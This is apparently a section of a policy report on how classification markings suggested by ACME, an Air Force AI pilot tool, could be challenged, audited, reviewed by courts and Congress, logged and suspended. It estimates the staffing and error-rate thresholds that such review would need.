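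Some replies described problems that ACME could easily have too. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and the Marine Corps said that the department's responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. An Air Force official who can't find out how a model works can still test it, refuse to buy it or limit what it does, so the supplier's secrecy doesn't excuse the official who deploys the model.

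The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the memo shows what the department wants done but isn't a formal instruction. The department agreed to write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

The ACME pilot doesn't have to wait for this. Feinberg has already told the under secretary for intelligence and security to write the pilot's supporting policies, and these could be binding. They could name the official who must act on a failed test, set a minimum time for each kind of review, and make a particular office responsible for suggestions that nobody checks.

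## How decisions can be reviewed and corrected

In an example from the previous section, the tool treated a distance in metres as kilometres and suggested "Secret" for a report about tents near a radar. Suppose a sergeant at another base reads the report and wants to pass it to an allied unit that will soon camp beside a similar radar. She can challenge the marking because she has a clearance, but a journalist who has never seen the report has to use other routes.

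The table lists the existing checks roughly in the order in which such a dispute would reach them.

| Check | Who can start it | What it can do | Independence from the Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge | Anyone with authorised access | Change the marking | None at first, but appeals can leave the department |
| Self-inspection | The agency | Correct markings | None |
| Review of guides | The guide's owner or the agency head | Change the guide | None |
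| Public request for declassification review | Any member of the public | Release all or part of a record | None at first, but appeals can leave the department |
| Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel | Someone whose challenge or request failed or got no answer | Declassify, unless the President overrules it | Partial: the Pentagon has one of six permanent seats |
| Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) | The office itself, or anyone who complains | Inspect, and require declassification after a violation | Part of the National Archives |
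| Inspector general | The inspector, often after a complaint or a request from Congress | Investigate and recommend | Inside the department, but outside its chain of command |
| Congress | Members and committees | Hold hearings, withhold money, change the law | Separate branch |
| Federal court | Anyone whose freedom-of-information request fails | Order release | Separate branch |

### A challenge from someone with access

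GAO's *National Security* (2021) describes how the Pentagon handles challenges to classification markings. The sergeant explains in writing why she thinks the marking is wrong, and an email is enough. The department sends her challenge to the official with original classification authority, here the radar's director, and should answer within 60 days. If it can't, it must tell her when it will. After 120 days without an answer, she can take the challenge directly to the interagency appeals panel.

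If the director refuses, the sergeant can appeal to an impartial official or panel within the department. If she loses again or hears nothing for 90 days, she can go to the interagency panel, but the allied unit may have left by then.

A challenge can evidently succeed even when several offices have an interest in the secret, as in the previous section's case about military personnel overseas. Officials told GAO that they had consulted classification authorities in the policy office, the intelligence and security office and the Joint Staff before the policy office declassified the information. Officials chose this example themselves, so it doesn't show how often such challenges succeed.

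The Pentagon reported 677 formal challenges to classification decisions in fiscal year 2017, out of 721 in the whole executive branch. Most of the department hardly used the procedure. In fiscal year 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists, 496 of the Pentagon's 633 challenges came from Pacific Command and 126 from the Missile Defense Agency, leaving 11 from the rest of the department. About 17.5% of challenges in 2016 overturned the classification.

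Pentagon officials told GAO that they had since received few formal challenges, if any, because people raised their doubts informally. A phone call is much quicker than a formal challenge, and the rules encourage people to try one first. But informal challenges generally leave no record and carry no right of appeal. If 40 people in different offices phone about the same faulty suggestion from an AI tool, each office may correct one report without anyone noticing that the tool keeps making the mistake.

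### Self-inspections and guide reviews

The order requires each agency to inspect its own classification programme, including by reviewing representative samples of original and derivative decisions. These inspections could reveal the mistake in the camp report even if nobody complained.

The public evidence on how well the Pentagon reviews and corrects its classification decisions is old. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) found that some commands ran effective programmes, while others had weak self-inspections, training and guides. Training at nine of the 19 organisations GAO reviewed left out basic principles, such as how to mark a document. The Pentagon office responsible for the programme had little involvement in what the organisations did.

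Guides also need checking. According to the DoD Inspector General, the official who issues a guide is responsible for keeping it accurate. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Only one met all the requirements. Two didn't give a classification level for every element of information, and three either lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader.

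A person who finds that a guide gives no classification level can phone the guide's owner. A language model may instead guess a plausible level, so ACME should refuse to use an incomplete line. At another agency, ISOO found a guide that met the rules, but none of the employees it interviewed used the guide or knew it existed. A tool that displays the relevant line would help a lot at that agency.

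### Public requests and the appeals panel

The journalist can ask the Pentagon to review the camp report for declassification, if she can describe it well enough for staff to find it. People mostly use this procedure for historical records. If the department refuses, she can appeal within it and then to the interagency panel. Under procedures ISOO (2026) published on 17 August, she can also go to the panel if she gets no first decision within a year, or no decision on her appeal within 180 days.

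The panel would probably take far longer than that. ISOO reports that in fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 of these appeals and closed another 44 because they didn't qualify or the requester withdrew. It received 34 new ones, and about 1,200 were waiting. At that rate, the backlog would shrink by 24 a year and take about 50 years to clear. ISOO says the panel released documents in appeal 2008-026 on 31 August 2026. Judging by the appeal number, the requester had probably waited about 18 years.

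Requesters who do get a decision often obtain at least part of what they asked for. In 2024 the panel released all or part of 26 of the 33 documents it considered. That 79% rate can't be used to estimate how much agencies wrongly withhold overall, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal and many of the documents are decades old. A small group of researchers dominates the process, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History*.

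Challenges from people with clearances rarely reach the panel. It received four such appeals between 2015 and GAO's 2021 report, closing three and deciding one against the agency. In fiscal year 2024 it decided one more, from someone at the National Security Agency. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark individual portions more precisely.

More than half of the cases waiting for the panel are there because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The panel can now vote to send these cases back to the agency for a faster review. But an agency that has already taken more than a year to give a first answer gets another year, so the change may reduce the panel's workload more than it helps the person waiting.

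The more important part of the August procedures for ACME is that a panel ruling sets a precedent. Agencies must change their guides to match it, so the entries in ACME's database would have to change too.

### Inspectors from outside the programme

ISOO can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the President. The office's director works under the Archivist of the United States, whom the President can remove, as President Trump did in February 2025. The office is still active and, by its own account, had issued at least eight notices in 2026 by early September.

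Its inspections are small. In fiscal year 2024 it inspected five agencies and read 161 classified documents, of which 34% contained errors. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't make the classification level wrong and which a tool could easily prevent. Four of the five agencies mainly used information classified by other agencies, so the 34% figure is a poor guide to the Pentagon's error rate.

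When ISOO inspects an agency, it aims to read about 1% of the derivatively classified documents the agency reports. That would be hard at the Pentagon. Across the government, officials made 52.8 million derivative decisions and 53,425 original ones in fiscal year 2015, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016), and 1% of the derivative decisions is 528,000. To check ACME, ISOO would need ACME's data in a form that a program can search.

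The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate more deeply, but can only recommend changes. In 2016 the inspector general followed up on 13 earlier recommendations about over-classification and found that the responsible office had carried out two fully and 11 partly, according to The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*. The President can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025. An inspector examining ACME would need both the supplier's and the government's test results to find out who knew about the confusion over units.

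### Congress

Members of Congress can ask the Pentagon to reconsider a classification, but officials disagree about whether members can appeal if it refuses. ISOO officials told GAO that members aren't "authorized holders" under the order and so can't appeal to the interagency panel. The Pentagon thinks they are. In 2020 Senator Chris Murphy went to the panel after the National Security Council did not answer his challenge, and the panel's executive secretary closed the case. Murphy and Senator Ron Wyden then introduced a bill to let members appeal to the panel, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

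For now, ISOO directs members of Congress to the Public Interest Declassification Board, which can only make recommendations to the President. The Board received three requests from members between 2014 and early 2021. It turned one down because too many records were involved and, in response to another, recommended releasing part of a document about the war in Afghanistan. More recently, the Board reported requests from both chambers.

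Congress has more influence over the tool than over any single marking. It can refuse to fund wider deployment until the Air Force reports error rates, or ask GAO to examine the test records. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that the party that won the November 2026 elections has promised close oversight of the Pentagon.

Congress may wait longer for answers from the company that supplies ACME's model. In November President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A contract could partly avoid this problem by requiring the supplier to give its test results to the Air Force, which Congress can ask directly.

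### What a court would want to know

The journalist can also request the report under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the Pentagon withholds it. The Act lets the Pentagon withhold records that are properly classified under an executive order. A judge can read a disputed record in private and decide independently whether it qualifies, but judges usually rely on an official's sworn account because they consider officials better at predicting the harm from disclosure.

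The leading example is *Military Audit Project v. Casey*, a 1981 case about the ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's sworn statements, holding that a court can rely on such statements if they are reasonably specific, they show that the information logically falls within an exemption, and there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith.

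Suppose ACME suggests "Secret" for 4,000 pages, and the radar's director accepts them all in four hours, or one every 3.6 seconds. She could truthfully swear that she approved the markings. But if she swore she had judged the likely harm from each page, the judge would be relying on expertise she hadn't used. The judge would have to ask what she did, as well as whether her explanation sounds plausible. Courts don't seem to have faced this question yet.

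The government can reasonably reply that officials have always relied on staff to read pages and draft their statements, and that the court is mainly concerned with whether the record is properly classified, however it got its marking. The director can also read the disputed page carefully before she swears to anything. That is probably enough for one report, but it works less well for 4,000 pages and doesn't help with records that no one requests.

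If ACME applied a clear line from a guide, the director can cite her own earlier judgment about the harm. If no line covered the page and she merely accepted the tool's suggestion, the journalist could argue that no authorised official made the original decision. The judge might then ask how long the director spent on each suggestion and how many she changed, and might read a sample of the pages.

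### Unclassified records about the tool

Some of the best evidence about ACME will be unclassified, including policies, contracts and perhaps overall error rates. At the end of June 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for a new power to withhold such records, according to *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

To be withheld, a record would have to be "controlled unclassified information", a broad label for material that needs some protection but is not secret. It would also have to be "national security information" that reveals a weakness that, if exploited, would probably cause significant damage or disruption. Finally, the Secretary of Defense would have to find in writing that the harm from release outweighs the public interest. The secretary could apply both labels himself, so he would control all three conditions.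 State and local governments would also have to withhold any such records they held.

There is a reasonable case for withholding some of this material, because a list of sentences that ACME gets wrong would help someone slip a secret past it. The Pentagon made a similar argument in July when it took 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapons tests off its public website, arguing that adversaries could use AI to combine their details (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026).

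But an overall error rate helps an attacker very little, and without it the public can't tell whether the tool works. Common Dreams' *Congress Urged to Reject Pentagon Effort to 'Hide Unclassified Information'* explains that under current law, the controlled label alone isn't enough to defeat a request, because the record must fall under one of the Act's exemptions. Under the proposal, the journalist's lawsuit would mostly concern whether the secretary had made the required finding. Even now, the Pentagon takes more than 260 days on average to answer a complex request and grants fewer than 17% of requests in full, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

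CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* covered the plan on 15 July, and more than 40 organisations later wrote to members of the House Oversight Committee to oppose it. Congress had not adopted it by late November. The House and Senate were still negotiating the annual defence bill, the legislation most likely to include it, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. It was unclear whether the final text would do so. If the proposal doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

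### What the tool should record

None of these reviewers can do much with a label alone. ACME should save a short record each time it makes a suggestion. For the camp report, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Sentence | The tents stood 300 metres from the antenna |
| Guide line | Detections beyond 280 kilometres are Secret (guide version 3) |
| Model and setting | Model version 2.1; suggests protection above a 10% score |
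| Suggestion | Secret, with a score of 94% |
| User's response | Accepted after six seconds |
| User's reason | None |
| Where the report went | Secret network; 14 people have opened it |

The sergeant needs only the first two entries to see that the line in the guide is about detections, not tents. The director can use the model version to find other reports with the same fault. An inspector would probably notice the six seconds, and a judge would notice the missing reason. If a user rejects a suggestion, the record should show the old and new markings and who made the change.

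A written reason matters most for original classification decisions and for anything that leaves the government's control. The official should write it herself, because she may have to defend it years later, when the AI model involved is no longer in use. For a routine marking, citing the relevant line of the classification guide is usually enough.

ACME has to save the original answer, since a language model can give a different one when someone repeats the question. At an assumed five kilobytes per record, 100,000 suggestions would take up half a gigabyte, so storing them is no obstacle. The Air Force should also keep a working copy of each old model, so that investigators can change a detail in the question, such as "metres" to "kilometres", and see whether the answer changes.

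The same format could also be used for decisions other than marking. According to Federal News Network, J.D. Smith, who led the Pentagon's declassification research, said that freedom-of-information requests, foreign disclosure and security review all follow the same steps. But the combined records would need at least as much protection as the documents they describe.

### A review process for 100,000 decisions a month

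Suppose a command uses ACME for 100,000 markings a month. The command's analysts accept or change each suggested marking as part of their ordinary work. A separate team, which doesn't report to the Air Force office that runs the pilot, then reviews some of the results. The volumes and times below are assumptions.

| Task | Number a month | Time for each | Staff hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second check before an irreversible step | 1,500 | 10 minutes | 250 |
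| Random audit | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 |
| Extra checks on rare and risky markings | 600 | 15 minutes | 150 |
| Users' challenges | 200 | 30 minutes | 100 |
| Correcting markings and telling holders | 70 | 2 hours | 140 |
| Repeat tests and reports | | | 80 |
| Total | | | 887 |

If each person can do six hours of careful review a day for 20 days a month, the team needs seven or eight people.

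A second person reads every document before it goes to the public, an ally or a less secure network. This reviewer chooses a classification level before seeing ACME's suggestion, and also looks for related records that are already public, since the tool may have judged the document without considering them.

**Audits.** The team checks 1,000 decisions at random, including ones nobody has questioned. If it finds eight mistakes, the best estimate is 800 wrong markings a month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 350 to 1,600.

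A random sample contains few Top Secret markings, so the team checks another 300 "Top Secret" suggestions to find any that are too high. It also checks 300 lower suggestions that it has reason to doubt, such as those involving numbers close to a limit in a classification guide, for missed secrets.

Suppose the extra checks find 15 and 12 mistakes. Combining all the samples gives 35 mistakes in 1,600 decisions, or 2.2%, nearly three times the rate in the random sample. The team must report the samples separately or weight them. Otherwise, the tool will look much worse than it is.

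Users can challenge a marking from the screen where they see it. Each challenge gets a number and an answer within five working days, and the user keeps the right to make a formal challenge. Two hundred challenges a month would be many more than the whole Pentagon reported in 2017, but most would replace phone calls. If 17.5% succeed, as in 2016, the team would correct 35 markings a month. When several people challenge the same guide line, the director can settle all their cases with one ruling.

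The 35 mistakes from the audits bring the total to 70 markings to correct. ACME uses its records to find any later documents that drew on each one, and to find and notify the people who opened it. If the new level is higher, the notice mustn't reveal the secret, so it should only tell the reader to isolate the file and call a secure number. If the new level is lower, ACME should also notify people who were previously refused the document.

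**Suspension.** Officials decide in advance what will make them suspend the tool. If they accept an error rate of 0.5%, they could suspend it whenever the monthly random audit finds ten or more mistakes. A tool with exactly that error rate would fail the audit about 3% of the time. A tool with twice that rate would fail 54% of the time and have a 90% chance of failing at least once in three months.

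An official should act on some mistakes without waiting for the monthly count. If ACME suggests "Unclassified" for a Top Secret passage and the document leaves the network, she should immediately stop ACME from handling releases. She should also suspend it if it stops saving records, or if someone has changed the model without repeating the tests. If the fault is limited to one line of the classification guide, she can switch off that line and leave the rest running. Analysts need to keep marking some documents by hand, because officials will hesitate to turn the tool off if analysts are out of practice.

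### Cost and delay

Seven or eight reviewers are expensive, especially if they need clearances for several restricted programmes. But 887 hours of review spread over 100,000 decisions is 32 seconds per decision. If ACME saves analysts an average of two minutes per decision, it still saves much more time than the review takes. If it saves only 20 seconds, the review takes more time than the tool saves, and the command would do better to use ACME only for searching guides.

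Larger systems would take less staff time per decision. A random sample of 1,000 gives almost the same precision for a million decisions as for 100,000. If the two audits, the tests and the reports stayed the same size and everything else grew tenfold, the team would need about 5,300 hours, or six times as many hours for ten times as many decisions. The audits would still have to cover all the guides in use, so a very varied collection would need larger samples.

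This plan wouldn't work for the Pentagon's paper backlog. Spending ten minutes on each of the 140 million pages would take 23 million hours, or about 11,700 staff-years. The department would have to sort the boxes by how much harm a mistake could do. People could read every page on weapons of mass destruction or living sources, and sample the routine files. Some secrets would get out that way, as some do now when the 25-year deadline passes without a review.

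Delay is a more serious objection in a war. A ten-minute check can become a two-day wait if one reviewer is ill and the other is on leave. Under this plan, only 1.5% of decisions wait for a second person, because the audits happen afterwards, but those decisions concern the documents that allies need. The command should measure the whole wait, including time in the queue, and have a reviewer on duty at night. When lives depend on it, a commander who already has authority to share the information should be able to send it at once and have it reviewed the next day. The later review can't bring the document back, but it can stop the command from repeating a mistake with other allies.
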